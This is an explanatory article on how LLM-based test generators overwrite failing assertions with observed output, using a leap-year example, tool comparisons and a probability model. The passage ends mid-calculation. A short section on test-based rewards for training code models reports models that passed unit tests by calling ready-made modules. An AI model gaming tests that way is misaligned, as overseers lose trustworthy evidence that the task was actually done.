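# Overwriting failing assertions with observed output: how generated tests become regression oracles

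## What is the difference between a specification oracle and a regression oracle?

A unit test is a short program that runs a small piece of software, such as a single function, and checks the result. Programmers write unit tests to find mistakes and to catch later changes that break working code. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now write unit tests too. Many of the tools built around these models run each new test immediately and, if a check fails, replace the expected result with whatever the software returned, so that the test passes. To understand what this gains and loses, we need to know where expected results come from.

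### The parts of a unit test

Take a function that decides whether a year is a leap year, the running example of Mughal and Bilal (2026), in *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, a review of 83 studies. A year is a leap year if it divides by 4, except that a year which divides by 100 must also divide by 400. So 2000 and 2024 are leap years and 1900 is not. In the programming language Python, a test of the function could look like this:

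```python
def test_1900():
    year = 1900
    result = is_leap_year(year)
    assert result == False
```

The function `is_leap_year` is the code under test. The two lines that set the year and call the function form the test prefix, the part of a test that puts the code into some state and runs it before anything is checked. The prefix is trivial here, but for a shop's ordering system it might create a customer, fill a basket and apply a voucher. The last line is the assertion, which compares the observed output with an expected value, `False`. If the two differ, the test stops and the testing framework reports a failure.

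A computer can generate prefixes by trying many inputs and keeping those that reach new parts of the code, but it cannot get the expected value `False` that way. Someone had to look up or remember the calendar rule.

A test oracle is whatever decides whether an output is correct, and in a unit test it is usually the assertion. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues define an oracle as a function that accepts or rejects a piece of observed behaviour, and they allow it to have no answer for some inputs. The oracle problem is the difficulty of finding a reliable way to tell correct outputs from incorrect ones. This is easy for a program that identifies leap years, but people write many programs precisely because they do not know the answer, so they have no list of correct outputs to compare against. Without an automatic oracle, a person has to inspect the results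 one by one.

### Seven places an expected value can come from

In their review, Mughal and Bilal sort oracles by seven sources of authority. An oracle's source of authority is what one would cite to defend a pass or a fail. Two assertions can have identical text and still rest on different sources.

| Source of authority | What one points to | Applied to `is_leap_year(1900)` |
|---|---|---|
| Specification-derived | A description of intended behaviour | The calendar rule gives `False` |
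| Implementation-derived | The current code, or the tests that already exist for it | Whatever the function returns today |
| Reference-differential | A separate implementation | Whatever another library returns |
| Regression-from-prior-version | An earlier version of the same program | Whatever the last release returned |
| Model-parametric | A language model's own knowledge, with no outside reference | The answer that the model gives from its training |
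| Human-elicited | Criteria that a person supplies for this judgement | A reviewer's decision |
| Implicit-intrinsic | Crashes or malformed output | Either answer passes, provided the function does not crash |

A specification oracle takes its expected value from a description of what the code should do. The description can be a logical formula, a written requirement or a docstring, which is a short comment where a programmer states what a function is for. Mughal and Bilal's criterion is that other people can inspect the description and check the verdict against it. Such a test can exist before the code does. *Correct Tests Are Not Enough* (2026) stresses that, in that situation, there is no existing program to trust as a source of expected behaviour, so the test has to express the intention directly.

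Specification oracles take a lot of work because someone must write the specification and a person or model must understand it. Barr and colleagues observe that specifications are often missing and go out of date quickly where they exist. *Hallucination to Consensus* (2025), a paper on generating Java tests, reports that understanding requirements and edge cases is the hard part, and that tools have avoided this by generating regression oracles. A specification can also be wrong. Mughal and Bilal concede that a defective one may deserve less trust than a well-validated second implementation, and they present their ranking of sources as a conceptual claim, without measured error rates to support it.

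A regression oracle takes its expected value from the output of some version of the code. For example, a tool can run `is_leap_year(1900)` and write the result into the assertion. In the table's terms, regression oracles are the prior-version oracles and those implementation-derived oracles whose value comes from a run. A language model can also predict the output by reading the code without running it, but the expected value is still based on the code. Recording output requires no documentation or knowledge of calendars, so a tool can do it thousands of times.

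Let `spec(x)` be the output that the specification requires for input x, `old(x)` the output recorded from an earlier version, and `new(x)` the output of the version under test. A test passes under a specification oracle when `new(x) = spec(x)`, and under a regression oracle when `new(x) = old(x)`. The two oracles can give different verdicts only on inputs where the earlier version was wrong, because on all other inputs `old(x)` equals `spec(x)`.

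### What recorded behaviour is good for

Regression testing therefore assumes, as Barr and colleagues state, that the previous version can serve as the oracle for existing functions. This is often sensible. Much working software has few tests and no reliable description, and people still have to change it.

In *Characterization Testing*, the programmer Michael Feathers shows how to test such legacy code. His example is a Java function, `formatText`, that seems to strip HTML-like tags from text using logic he considers improvised and probably broken. He writes a test named `x` with the dummy expected value `null` and runs it on the words "plain text". The test fails, and the failure message shows that the function returned the same two words. He pastes them into the assertion and gives the test a proper name. Feathers admits that this feels like cheating. The result is a characterization test,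 which documents what a system does, whether or not anyone wants it to do that. A programmer who then refactors the function (reorganises the code without meaning to change its behaviour) or rewrites it finds out at once if a recorded output has changed.

ploeh blog's *empirical characterization testing* (2025) points out that editing a test until it passes may leave an assertion that could never fail. The post recommends that the programmer break the code on purpose, for instance by commenting out a line, check that the assertion fails, and then undo the change. Software can automate this check with mutants, which are copies of the code that each contain one small artificial change, such as a `==` turned into a `!=`. The mutation score of a set of tests is the share of mutants that make at least one test fail.

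Sometimes a test should preserve a program's existing behaviour even when that behaviour is wrong according to the specification. Excel, for example, wrongly treats 1900 as a leap year. It copied this mistake from an older spreadsheet program, Lotus 1-2-3, so that users could move worksheets between the two. According to Microsoft's *Excel incorrectly assumes that the year 1900 is a leap year*, correcting the error would shift almost every date in existing worksheets by one day, whereas leaving it only produces wrong weekdays for dates before 1 March 1900. A test based on the calendar would keep failing on Excel, while a regression test would protect the behaviour Microsoft has decided to keep. Feathers recalls fixing a bug in his first years as a programmer, only for users to complain because they had come to depend on it. In his view, a system in production becomes, in a way, its own specification.

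In the Excel case, however, people knew the calendar rule, weighed the consequences and chose the odd behaviour. A recorded value doesn't show whether anyone made such a choice. `True` for 1900 looks the same in a test file whether it comes from a compatibility policy or from a line that a programmer forgot.

### The bug that was there already

A regression oracle cannot find a bug that the code already contained when somebody recorded its output. At that point `new` and `old` are the same version, so the assertion compares a value with itself, and any function with repeatable output passes.

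Suppose the programmer forgot about century years and wrote only this:

```python
def is_leap_year(year):
    return year % 4 == 0
```

The expression `year % 4` gives the remainder after division by 4, so the function returns `True` for 1900. A tool that records this output produces `assert is_leap_year(1900) == True`. This is a fault-enforcing test, because it passes while the function has the mistake and fails once somebody adds the century rule.

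*TOGA* (Dinella, Ryan and colleagues, 2021), which presents a method for predicting test oracles with a neural network, illustrates the difference with a stack, a data structure in which the last item added is the first removed. In the paper's faulty version, the method `pop`, which should remove an item, does nothing. A test pushes one number onto the stack, calls `pop`, and checks whether the stack is empty. The correct assertion is that it is empty. With a regression oracle, the kind the Java test generator EvoSuite uses, the test instead asserts that the stack is not empty, because it still held the number when the test ran.

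Crashes are a partial exception. If the code crashes during recording, the tool can report the crash without any expected value, which is the implicit-intrinsic source in the table. A person reading the recorded values may also notice one that looks wrong, and Feathers expects this to happen often. In that case the person is the oracle, and the recorded test only supplies the values to inspect.

### False failures and true failures

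Suppose a language model writes a test based on what it infers the function should do, and the test fails. This is a true failure if the code is wrong and the expected value is right. It is a false failure if the code is right but the expected value is wrong because the model applied the wrong rule or made an arithmetic error.

A failure message does not show whether the code or the test is wrong. The framework reports that it expected `False` and got `True` when a correct test runs on the faulty function above, and that it expected `True` and got `False` when a mistaken test runs on a correct function. A reader who knows the calendar can tell which side is wrong in each case. When nobody has the right answers at hand, each message shows only that two values differ, and a reader cannot tell which of them is `spec(x)`. Both values can also be wrong. If a function returns 366 days for the year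 1900 and the test expects 364, the test fails, but the right answer is 365.

*Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) counts a failing test as a true positive for a given revision of the code only if an oracle, separate from the test, also gives "fail" as the correct result for that test on that revision. The paper does not specify where the oracle's verdict comes from, and adds that engineers may reach different verdicts.

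Researchers can get the second verdict by using bugs that already have a fix. In *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code*, Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026) use Defects4J, a collection of real bugs from open-source Java projects with a faulty and a repaired version of each program. They run every test on both versions. A test has found the bug if it fails on the faulty version and passes on the repaired one, and it is a false alarm if it fails on the repaired version.

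One of their examples is a Java method that compares two pieces of text and should treat them as equal whenever the characters match, even if they are stored as different types of object. The faulty version returns "not equal" for two copies of "abc" stored as different types. When given the faulty code, a model wrote a test whose expected result was "not equal", which passes on that code and so misses the bug. When given a description of the method's purpose instead of the code, the model wrote a test whose expected result was "equal", which fails on the faulty code and correctly reveals the bug.

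Newly written code has no earlier version that a developer or a test-generation tool can compare it with. Suppose the tool responds to every failure by copying the observed output into the assertion. This fixes the test if the code was correct, but if the code has a bug, it replaces the correct expected value with the buggy output, and the test then accepts the bug.

### Tests as a reward

Test results are now also used to train models that write code. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a scoring program gives each attempt a number called the reward, and training makes the higher-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey of such scoring methods, describes running the code as the most faithful reward for code generation wherever tests or a compiler can provide feedback.

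The scoring program can be very short. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) prints a teaching version that saves the model's program, the candidate solution, in one file and the tests in another, runs the tests with a time limit of three seconds, and returns 1.0 if they pass and 0.0 otherwise. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Rank-Masked Policy Optimization for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning in Code Generation*, state the standard rule as a formula. For a program C and a set of test inputs I₁ to Iₘ with expected outputs O₁ to Oₘ:

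R(C) = 1 if Exec(C, Iⱼ) = Oⱼ for every j, and R(C) = 0 otherwise,

where Exec(C, Iⱼ) is what the program returns on input Iⱼ. They call this reward reliable only when the set of tests is complete and the expected outputs deserve trust.

If the tests are incomplete, a model can earn the reward without doing the task. *TritonRL* (2025) describes models that had to write their own kernels, which are small programs for graphics processors, but passed the unit tests by calling ready-made modules instead. If even one expected output is wrong, a correct program gets no reward, because the rule requires every output to match. For example, if the tests record `True` for 1900, a solution that applies the full leap-year rule scores 0, while one that only checks divisibility by 4 can still score 1.

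## How does a pipeline overwrite a failing assertion?

Test generators were writing observed outputs into assertions well before language models wrote tests. EvoSuite, the Java tool from the stack example, uses an evolutionary algorithm to search for test prefixes that reach as much of the code as possible, then records what the code did. Randoop, also for Java, builds its prefixes at random. As Daniel, Jagannath and colleagues describe in *ReAssert*, it starts from short sequences of method calls, adds randomly chosen calls, runs each sequence and uses the results to build the next ones. It can then output tests that assert the values it observed. In one example, a test puts the number 1 into a queue, looks at the last item and then removes an item. The assertions require the last two calls to return 1, because both did during the recording.

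Neither tool has an expected value before it runs the code, so recording the output cannot overwrite an earlier judgement about the right answer.

### Repairing tests that people wrote

ReAssert, the tool that Daniel and colleagues built, does the same to assertions that already have an expected value. It is meant for developers who deliberately change a program's behaviour and then find that old tests fail because they check for the old behaviour. The running example is a shopping cart with an anniversary coupon, which gives customers a free pen for every pen they buy. One test puts two red pens at $3 each into the cart and asserts that the total is 3.0. The shop then limits the coupon to black pens. The developer changes the code correctly, the total for two red pens becomes 6.0, and the test fails. ReAssert suggests replacing 3.0 with 6.0 and updating the expected text in a second assertion,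 which checks the printed bill.

To find these values, ReAssert modifies the assertion methods so that a failing assertion reports both its expected and actual values. It reruns the test, catches the failure and uses the stack trace, the list of method calls active at the failure, to find the line that needs changing. Then it picks one of seven repair strategies, edits the test and recompiles it. If the test now fails at a later assertion, ReAssert repeats the process, up to ten times by default.

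The simplest strategy replaces a literal value, as in the pen example. Others turn `assertTrue` into `assertFalse`, reverse a comparison such as `<`, or trace an expected value back to where the test defines it. When the value is an object with no simple written form, ReAssert replaces the failing assertion with checks on the object's properties. For example, when the developers of the charting library JFreeChart changed a default margin from 0 to 4, ReAssert turned one failed assertion into separate checks that included the top, bottom, left and right margins. If the code throws an exception, ReAssert rewrites the test to require that exception.

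ReAssert leaves the application code alone and changes as little of the test as it can. It also requires the developer's approval. The developer sees the old and new versions of the test side by side and can confirm, edit or reject the repair.

Two research teams tried ReAssert on their own software. The team developing Basset, a tool for checking concurrent programs, accepted 15 of 17 suggested repairs, and the team developing Deterministic Parallel Java, an extension of the Java language, accepted 14 of 20. ReAssert had a repair for all 37 failures, but the eight repairs the developers rejected were for failures caused by regressions, which are new bugs in code that used to work. Without the approval step, about one in five repairs would have made a test expect buggy behavior.

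Daniel and colleagues also ran a controlled study with 18 people, most of them graduate students. The participants changed the shopping cart to meet new requirements and repaired the tests that failed. Half the participants used ReAssert and half did not. ReAssert could make 131 of the 135 failing tests pass. In the group without ReAssert, 67 of the 73 repairs were identical to what it would have proposed. When the printed bill changed, this group mostly copied the new text from the failure message into the test, as Feathers does in his characterization tests.

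The participants with ReAssert introduced 12 bugs, and the others introduced 8. The researchers suggest that people may have relied on the tool too much, and most participants worried that it could make developers careless. Each group had nine people and the requirements were deliberately vague, so the difference could also be due to chance.

The last part of the evaluation used open-source projects. When the researchers ran old tests on newer versions of the code, ReAssert repaired 45% of the failures in hand-written tests and 97% of those in Randoop's tests, which have a much simpler structure. They then ran tests on mutants, which are programs with small artificial changes, to imitate software evolution. ReAssert had an applicable strategy for 85% of the failures in hand-written tests and 98% of those in Randoop's, although the researchers did not check whether the repaired tests passed.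 Testers normally use mutants to imitate bugs, so the result can also be read as showing that ReAssert's strategies apply to a broken program about as easily as to one changed on purpose.

Some developers also used ReAssert to complete new tests. They left the expected values blank, and the tool filled them in with the observed output, as Randoop does.

### What is different when a language model writes the test

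When a language model writes `assert is_leap_year(1900) == False`, the expected value, `False`, is its guess at what the function should return. The guess may come from the function's name, the code in the prompt or training data about calendars. Overwriting replaces that guess with the recorded output.

ReAssert was built for tests that used to pass and now fail. Such a failure shows that the program's behaviour has changed, and the developer usually knows what they changed and why. A newly generated test has never passed, so its failure doesn't show a change in behaviour, and in an automatic pipeline there may be nobody to look at it.

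Early systems guessed wrong most of the time. In *Effective Test Generation Using Pre-trained Large Language Models and Mutation Testing*, Moradi Dakhel, Nikanjam and colleagues (2023) tried two models, Codex and Llama 2 Chat, on 164 short Python problems. The prompts contained the code but no description of its purpose. Between 60% and 64% of the assertions in the models' first tests were wrong about the function's behaviour. Both models are now several generations old, so these rates are weak evidence about current ones, but they explain why people who built such tools wanted an automatic repair.

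The code in that experiment consisted of reference solutions, so every wrong assertion was a false failure and overwriting could only help.

### The procedure in pseudocode

Stripped of the details that differ between tools, the procedure looks like this:

```
for each test that the model wrote:
    repeat up to N times:
        run the test on the code under test
        if the test passes:
            keep it and go on to the next test
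        if an assertion failed:
            actual = the value that the code returned
            write actual into the assertion as its expected value
        otherwise:
            try another kind of repair
    if the test has still not passed:
        discard it
```

Tools get the actual value in different ways. ReAssert modifies the assertion methods, as described above. A tool can also extract the value from the failure report, where the testing framework prints it next to the expected value. For a simple function, a tool can call the function again with the test's input and keep the result.

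The tool has to rerun the test because a failed assertion normally stops it. If a test has three wrong assertions, the first run reveals only one. A rerun can also expose outputs that change between runs, such as the current time or a number based on an object's memory address. The tool cannot fix these assertions by copying in the observed value, since the next run may return a different one. A single rerun can miss unstable outputs, and Daniel and colleagues ran Randoop's tests many times to remove the unstable tests.

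The loop discards every test that doesn't end up passing. It has no step that uses a specification and no branch for the case in which the code is wrong.

One practical reason tool builders insist on passing tests is that mutation testing only makes sense if the tests pass on the original code. An assertion with a wrong expected value fails on the original program and will probably fail on most mutants too, so it would appear to detect changes unrelated to what it checks. Moradi Dakhel and colleagues give this as the reason for their repair step.

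### The rules in MuTAP, YATE and TestART

MuTAP, the system of Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, has the simplest rule. For each assertion, it runs the program on the test's input and compares the result with the asserted output. If they differ, it replaces the asserted output with the program's. Moradi Dakhel and colleagues call this step "Intended Behavior Repair", and their pseudocode stores the program's output in a variable named `expected_output`. These names are accurate only when the program's output is the intended one, as it was in the paper's experiments, which used reference solutions. Given a developer's unfinished function, MuTAP would make the same replacement whether or not the output was intended.

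MuTAP drops an assertion if the program rejects the type of the test's input, such as when the function needs a list of integers and the test supplies text. This usually removes a mistake by the model. But suppose the specification for `is_leap_year` says that it must also accept a year written as text, and the call `is_leap_year("1900")` crashes because of a bug in the code. MuTAP would drop the assertion that exposed the bug.

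In the MuTAP experiments, the repair step corrected 82% to 87% of the wrong assertions in the models' first tests. MuTAP then adds the repaired tests to the prompt, along with a mutant they failed to detect, and asks the model for more tests. Only 11% to 23% of the assertions in these new tests were wrong. The researchers think the repaired tests help because they show the model how the program is meant to behave. If the program had a bug, though, the prompt would present buggy outputs as correct behaviour, and the model's next assertions might follow them.

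*YATE* (Konstantinou, Degiovanni and colleagues, 2025) describes a more elaborate set of rules for Java. YATE starts with simple values, replacing an explicit number or piece of text with the one the code produced and reversing assertions such as `assertTrue` and `assertNotNull` when they fail.

YATE then handles exceptions. If the code throws an unexpected exception, YATE replaces the last assertion with one that requires it. If the test requires an exception and the code throws none, YATE changes `assertThrows` to `assertDoesNotThrow`. Suppose a model writes a test that a bank account must reject a withdrawal of minus five dollars, but the programmer forgot that check. The account accepts the withdrawal, the test fails, and YATE changes the test to require that the account accept the withdrawal.

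Some exceptions arise because the test itself is badly written, so YATE keeps a list of exceptions that it does not turn into expected results. By default, the list covers errors in using mocks, which are objects that stand in for other parts of the system during a test. If these rules do not make the test pass, YATE sends the error log to the language model and prompts it to fix the assertions, up to three times by default. It also undoes any change that stops the test from compiling.

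Konstantinou and colleagues treat overwriting a failing assertion as part of regression testing, where the observed output is the accepted standard. They note that it is hard to tell whether a passing assertion should fail, but easy to make a failing one pass. When their tool, YATE, generated tests one class at a time and applied all its repairs, including fixes for compilation errors, about 90% of the tests passed, compared with 51% for a plain prompt. Repairing an assertion this way ensures only that it agrees with the code.

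TestART, which Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *TestART*, present as a way to generate and repair Java tests in alternation, uses five fixed templates. The researchers preferred templates because language models tended to repeat their own mistakes when asked to correct them. One template adds missing imports so that the test compiles, and the others deal with failures during the run:

| What went wrong | What TestART's template does |
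|---|---|
| `assertTrue`, `assertFalse`, `assertNull` or `assertNotNull` fails | Switches to the opposite assertion |
| `assertEquals` fails | Replaces the expected value with the actual one from the test report |
| A call throws an exception | Wraps the call in code that catches this exception |
| The test catches the wrong type of exception | Adds a clause that catches the type that occurred |

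Failed `assertEquals` statements made up 40% of the errors during test runs, and failed true-or-false assertions another 25%. TestART repaired nearly all of the true-or-false failures, which is unsurprising because those assertions allow only two answers. It repaired 65% of the `assertEquals` failures, where complicated data types made repair harder. If its repair templates don't work, TestART prompts the language model for one repair and discards tests that still fail.

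TestART removes comments from the code before sending it to the model, which affects what the model can guess. It does this partly because comments that contradict the code can mislead the model. But such a contradiction may also be the only sign of a bug. If a comment above `is_leap_year` gave the century rule but the code didn't implement it, the model would see the faulty code without the comment.

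After a successful repair, TestART also replaces the model's original answer in the conversation with the repaired test. The model then continues as if it had written the repaired version. Gu and colleagues do this to stop the model from returning to its earlier errors. If the original value was correct and the code was wrong, the correct value is now missing from both the conversation and the test file.

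### Four responses to a failing test

An automatic pipeline can handle a failing test in four ways. It can overwrite the assertion by rule, send the failure message back to the model and ask for a new version, weaken the assertion until it accepts the observed output, or discard the test. Real systems combine these methods. YATE overwrites first and asks the model later, while MuTAP overwrites most assertions and discards a few.

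All four get rid of a misleading test when the failure is false, but they handle a true failure differently. The table shows this for the correct assertion `is_leap_year(1900) == False` when the function lacks the century rule.

| Response | Possible result | On the faulty function | After a developer fixes the function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overwrite by rule | `is_leap_year(1900) == True` | Passes | Fails |
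| Re-prompt with the failure message | The model chooses, often `True` | Passes | Fails if the model chose `True` |
| Weaken the assertion | `is_leap_year(1900) in (True, False)` | Passes | Passes |
| Discard the test | No test | Nothing to run | Nothing to run |

Overwriting by rule always produces a fault-enforcing test in this case. The other responses need a little more explanation.

Hayet, Scott and d'Amorim, in *CHATASSERT*, describe a system that re-prompts a language model when an assertion fails. The prompt tells the model which error occurred and asks it to fix the assertion. The model could, in principle, conclude from the failure message that the code is wrong, but the system doesn't give it that option. In one example from a database project, the test clears the flag that marks a document as modified. The model first asserted that the document was still marked as modified. After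 the failure message, it switched from `assertTrue` to `assertFalse`, which was what the project's developers had written.

Hayet and colleagues state that this step assumes the program has no bugs. They argue that a developer who writes a test expects it to pass, and that error messages contain useful information. They also think their method is less likely than a regression tool to assert irrelevant behaviour, because it does not record the program's state. But an error message often includes the actual output, which the model can copy. In another of their examples, the test merges the sets {a, b} and {b, c, d} into one collection and checks its size. The right answer is 5 if the collection keeps both copies of b and 4 if it does not. CHATASSERT found the developers' value of 5 only when it could use feedback from the failed run.

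With this feedback, CHATASSERT's first answer matched the developers' assertion in 45% of cases, compared with 35% without it. The assumption that the code is correct suited this experiment, because the task was to recover assertions that developers had already written and that passed on the existing code. On faulty code, CHATASSERT would reject the correct assertion each time the model gave it, because it only accepts assertions that pass.

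**Weakening.** A weaker assertion accepts more outputs than the original did. TestART's template for exceptions is an example. Applied to a call that pays an order, it produces this Java code:

```java
try {
    order.pay(5);
} catch (IllegalArgumentException e) {
    // Expected
}
```

TestART's test passes whether `pay` throws the exception or works normally. ReAssert adds `fail();` directly after the call, so its test fails when no exception occurs. If the exception is a bug, ReAssert's test will fail when somebody fixes it, while TestART's will keep passing. That makes less trouble for the person fixing the bug, but TestART's test won't detect the same exception if it comes back later. The test still runs the call, so it counts towards code coverage, the share of the code that the tests execute.

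If the pipeline deletes the failing test, nobody learns about the bug from it, but no test asserts the buggy output as correct either. The pipeline also loses the test's prefix, which may have been hard to build and may have reached code that no other test reaches. Daniel and colleagues built ReAssert partly because developers tend to delete broken tests when many break, and a smaller set of tests catches fewer regressions later.

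### A leap-year function from the first test to the bug fix

Suppose a programmer has just written the faulty version of the function, which only checks `year % 4 == 0`, and a language model writes three tests for it:

```python
def test_ordinary_leap_year():
    assert is_leap_year(2024) == True

def test_1900_is_not_a_leap_year():
    assert is_leap_year(1900) == False

def test_2000():
    assert is_leap_year(2000) == False
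```

The first two are correct. The third is wrong because the model applied the rule that years divisible by 100 are not leap years but left out the exception for years divisible by 400. The pipeline runs all three. The test for 2024 passes, and the other two fail because the function returns `True` where they assert `False`.

The failure for 1900 is true and the one for 2000 is false, but the pipeline sees the same pair of values in both. It replaces `False` with `True` in each assertion and runs the tests again. Now all three pass:

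| Year | Model's guess | Function's output | Value after overwriting | Correct value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | `True` | `True` | `True` | `True` |
| 1900 | `False` | `True` | `True` | `False` |
| 2000 | `False` | `True` | `True` | `True` |

The pipeline has repaired one test and spoiled another. The spoiled test now reads:

```python
def test_1900_is_not_a_leap_year():
    assert is_leap_year(1900) == True
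```

The test's name still contains the model's original guess, because the rule replaces only values. A careful reader might notice that the name contradicts the assertion, but not if the test had a less informative name, such as `test_2`. ReAssert's approval step would at least have shown the developer the proposed change from `False` to `True` before it went into the file.

Months later, a customer complains about a date in 1900, and a second developer adds the missing rule:

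```python
def is_leap_year(year):
    return year % 4 == 0 and (year % 100 != 0 or year % 400 == 0)
```

The function is now correct for all three years. The tests for 2024 and 2000 pass, but the test for 1900 fails with the message that it expected `True` and got `False`. To the developer, this looks like any other regression, because a test that had passed for months broke as soon as they edited the function.

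A developer who knows the calendar rule will correct the test. One who trusts the tests more than the customer may undo the fix, or add a special case that returns `True` for 1900. If the developer runs the overwriting tool again instead, it will change the assertion back to `False`, which is correct this time because the tool copies the output of the fixed function.

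## When does overwriting improve a test suite, and by which measure?

In the leap-year example, overwriting repaired one test and spoiled another, so two of the suite's three expected values were correct both before and after the change. The balance would be different with other code or another model. It also depends on the measure, because a suite can get better at detecting future changes while getting worse at finding existing bugs.

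### The case for keeping a failing test

When a language model reads long-used code once and guesses its output, a mismatch is more likely to be the model's mistake than a bug in the code. *Quality Assessment of Python Tests Generated by Large Language Models* (2025) found assertion errors in the tests from all three models it covered, and attributes them to wrong expectations about how the code behaves.

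Wrong expected values are only one reason generated tests fail, though. In *Beyond Coverage and Mutation*, Shi, Luo and colleagues (2026) had four newer models, including GPT-5.4, write 14,320 tests for 895 complex Java functions. Of these tests, 19.7% did not run successfully, and 15.6% of the test failures involved an incorrect assertion. Other problems included compilation errors and runtime exceptions. On code like this, copying the right value into the assertion would fix only a minority of the failing tests.

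A test with a wrong expected value may still have a useful prefix. Konstantinou and colleagues, who built YATE, call such tests a "missed opportunity". Their experiments include a class called `Pay`, from a program that connects to the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. To create a `Pay` object, a test must supply two strings, a boolean and two other objects, one of them from a class that the test's author must first find elsewhere in the project. If a model gets this setup right but asserts the wrong result, deleting the test discards the setup, which was the hard part to write. *Large Language Models for Unit Test Generation* (2025), a review of 178 publications, also warns that filtering may discard useful tests.

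Overwriting also takes little time. In MuTAP, correcting the expected values took 0.38 seconds per problem on average, while building the first prompts and getting the model's answers took about 10 seconds.

Finally, if the team has decided that the current version is the standard, a test that contradicts it is wrong by definition.

### What YATE gained from repairing tests

Konstantinou and colleagues tested YATE on all 393 classes of six open-source Java projects, mainly with the model GPT-4o-mini. They compared it with a plain system that asks the model for tests once and then sends back error logs, up to five times, for tests that do not compile. When both systems worked on one class at a time, the results were:

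| | Plain prompting | YATE |
|---|---|---|
| Tests written | 3,232 | 4,948 |
| Tests that compiled | 2,865 | 4,681 |
| Tests that passed | 1,633 (50.5%) | 4,462 (90.2%) |
| Lines of code covered | 33.5% | 60.7% |
| Mutation score | 22.1% | 41.4% |

More than 1,200 of the plain system's tests compiled but did not pass. The extreme case was the Binance project, where 509 of the plain system's 515 tests compiled but only 73 passed. With YATE, 825 of 840 passed.

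YATE differs from plain prompting in four ways, so the table does not isolate the effect of its assertion repair. To measure each component's effect, the researchers replaced one at a time with its plain counterpart. Replacing YATE's rules for failing assertions reduced line coverage from 60.7% to 49.3% and the mutation score from 41.4% to 31.9%. Replacing the step that fixes compilation errors had a similar effect, reducing them to 47.6% and 30.9%.

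The 49.3% is for a system that still repaired tests, using a loop of up to five further prompts instead of YATE's rules. The experiment therefore compares two kinds of repair, and the drop with no repair at all could be larger. The paper elsewhere describes this loop as a way to fix tests that do not compile, so it is unclear how much the loop helped with failing assertions.

The coverage gain also comes partly from how the researchers counted. Before measuring coverage and mutation score, they removed every test that did not pass. A failing test therefore added nothing to either measure, however much code it ran, but the same test counted fully once a tool had changed its expected value.

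With the newer GPT-4.1, the full YATE method raised line coverage only from 44.7% to 50.8%, and the mutation score from 32.6% to 39.7%. With DeepSeek V3, line coverage rose from 47.0% to 56.7%. With plain prompting, both models did better than GPT-4o-mini, so YATE may have had less to repair. All three models are now old, and the gain for a current model could be even smaller.

### Comparing the code's accuracy with the model's

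Nobody checked YATE's new expected values against a specification, so we can't learn from its results how many were correct. A small calculation shows what that number depends on.

Let p be the probability that the code returns the right output for a test's input, and q the probability that the model's expected value is right. Assume for now that the two events are independent, so the model is no more likely to be wrong where the code is wrong. Assume also that if both are wrong, they give different values. A test then passes only if both are right, so it passes with probability pq and fails with probability 1 − pq.

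The table gives the four possible cases, with the number of tests out of 100 for two choices of p and q:

| Code | Expected value | Outcome | Share | p = 0.9, q = 0.7 | p = 0.4, q = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Passes | pq | 63 | 24 |
| Right | Wrong | False failure | p(1 − q) | 27 | 16 |
| Wrong | Right | True failure | (1 − p)q | 7 | 36 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Fails, and neither value is right | (1 − p)(1 − q) | 3 | 24 |

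In the first choice, the code is right 90% of the time and the model 70%. Of the 100 tests, 37 fail. False failures make up p(1 − q)/(1 − pq) of these, which is 27 out of 37, or 73%. True failures make up (1 − p)q/(1 − pq), which is 7 out of 37, or 19%. In the remaining 8%, the code has a bug and the model is also wrong.

After overwriting, every expected value equals the code's output, so it is right exactly when the code is right. The accuracy of the oracles moves from q to p. Here it rises from 70% to 90%, because overwriting corrects 27 values and spoils 7. In general the change is

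p(1 − q) − (1 − p)q = p − q,

so overwriting makes the expected values more accurate on average if the code is right more often than the model.

In the second case, the code is right 40% of the time and the model 60%. Of 100 tests, 76 fail, and 36 of those failures reveal real bugs. Overwriting corrects 16 expected values but spoils 36 that were right, so accuracy falls from 60% to 40%.

After overwriting, the tests detect none of the existing bugs in either case. In the first case, the suite becomes more accurate as a whole, but 7 tests that had the right answer and failed because of a bug now pass. Whether overwriting is worthwhile depends on how the tests will be used. Someone looking for bugs would have to read about five of the original failures for each one caused by a bug, and might well do that for a banking system. For someone who is about to reorganise old code and wants a record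 of its behaviour, the 37 failures are mostly a nuisance.

A pipeline could also discard the failing tests. In this simple model, that would leave 63 tests in the first case, all correct. Overwriting keeps another 37, of which 27 have the right expected value and 10 enforce a fault. In the second case, discarding leaves 24 correct tests, and overwriting adds 16 correct ones and 60 that enforce a fault. In both cases, the tests that overwriting saves are less likely to be correct than those in the suite as a whole.

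The value of p depends on the inputs as well as the code. The faulty leap-year function that only checks `year % 4 == 0` is wrong for three years in every 400, so p is above 99% for a year picked at random. But the model in the example tested 2024, 1900 and 2000, because a sensible tester tries the special cases. On these three years, p was two thirds. The model was also right on two of the three, so p − q was zero and overwriting did not change the accuracy.

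MuTAP's experiments are at the opposite extreme. The code was correct, so p was 1, but q was only about 0.4 for the models' first assertions. When Moradi Dakhel and colleagues left out the wrong assertions, Llama 2 Chat's tests killed 318 of 1,260 mutants, meaning that at least one test failed on each. After repair, the tests killed 1,059. The repair step also fixed syntax errors, which accounts for some of the gain, so this is not a clean comparison of overwriting with discarding.

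The repaired tests also found real bugs in programs other than the one that supplied the expected values. Moradi Dakhel and colleagues generated tests from the correct solutions to five assignments in a Python course and ran them on 1,710 faulty student submissions. Before MuTAP used mutants to ask for more tests, repaired tests from Llama 2 Chat detected up to 88% of the submissions. Tests from Pynguin, a search-based test generator, detected 68%. The observed output could serve as a specification because it came from a correct program.

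### When the code and the model make the same mistake

When a model reads code before writing tests for it, the code influences the tests. Zhao and colleagues gave 11 models the faulty and repaired versions of 318 Java methods. The models wrote more tests that asserted the bug, and fewer that exposed it, when the prompt contained the faulty version. Faulty code also shifted the models' measured preferences between candidate tests towards those that asserted the faulty behaviour.

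To see how this changes the calculation, keep p = 0.9 and q = 0.7, but let the model be right on 75% of the inputs that the code handles correctly and on only 25% of those it gets wrong. Suppose that on half of the latter the model also expects exactly the value that the code returns. These numbers are invented. Out of 100 tests:

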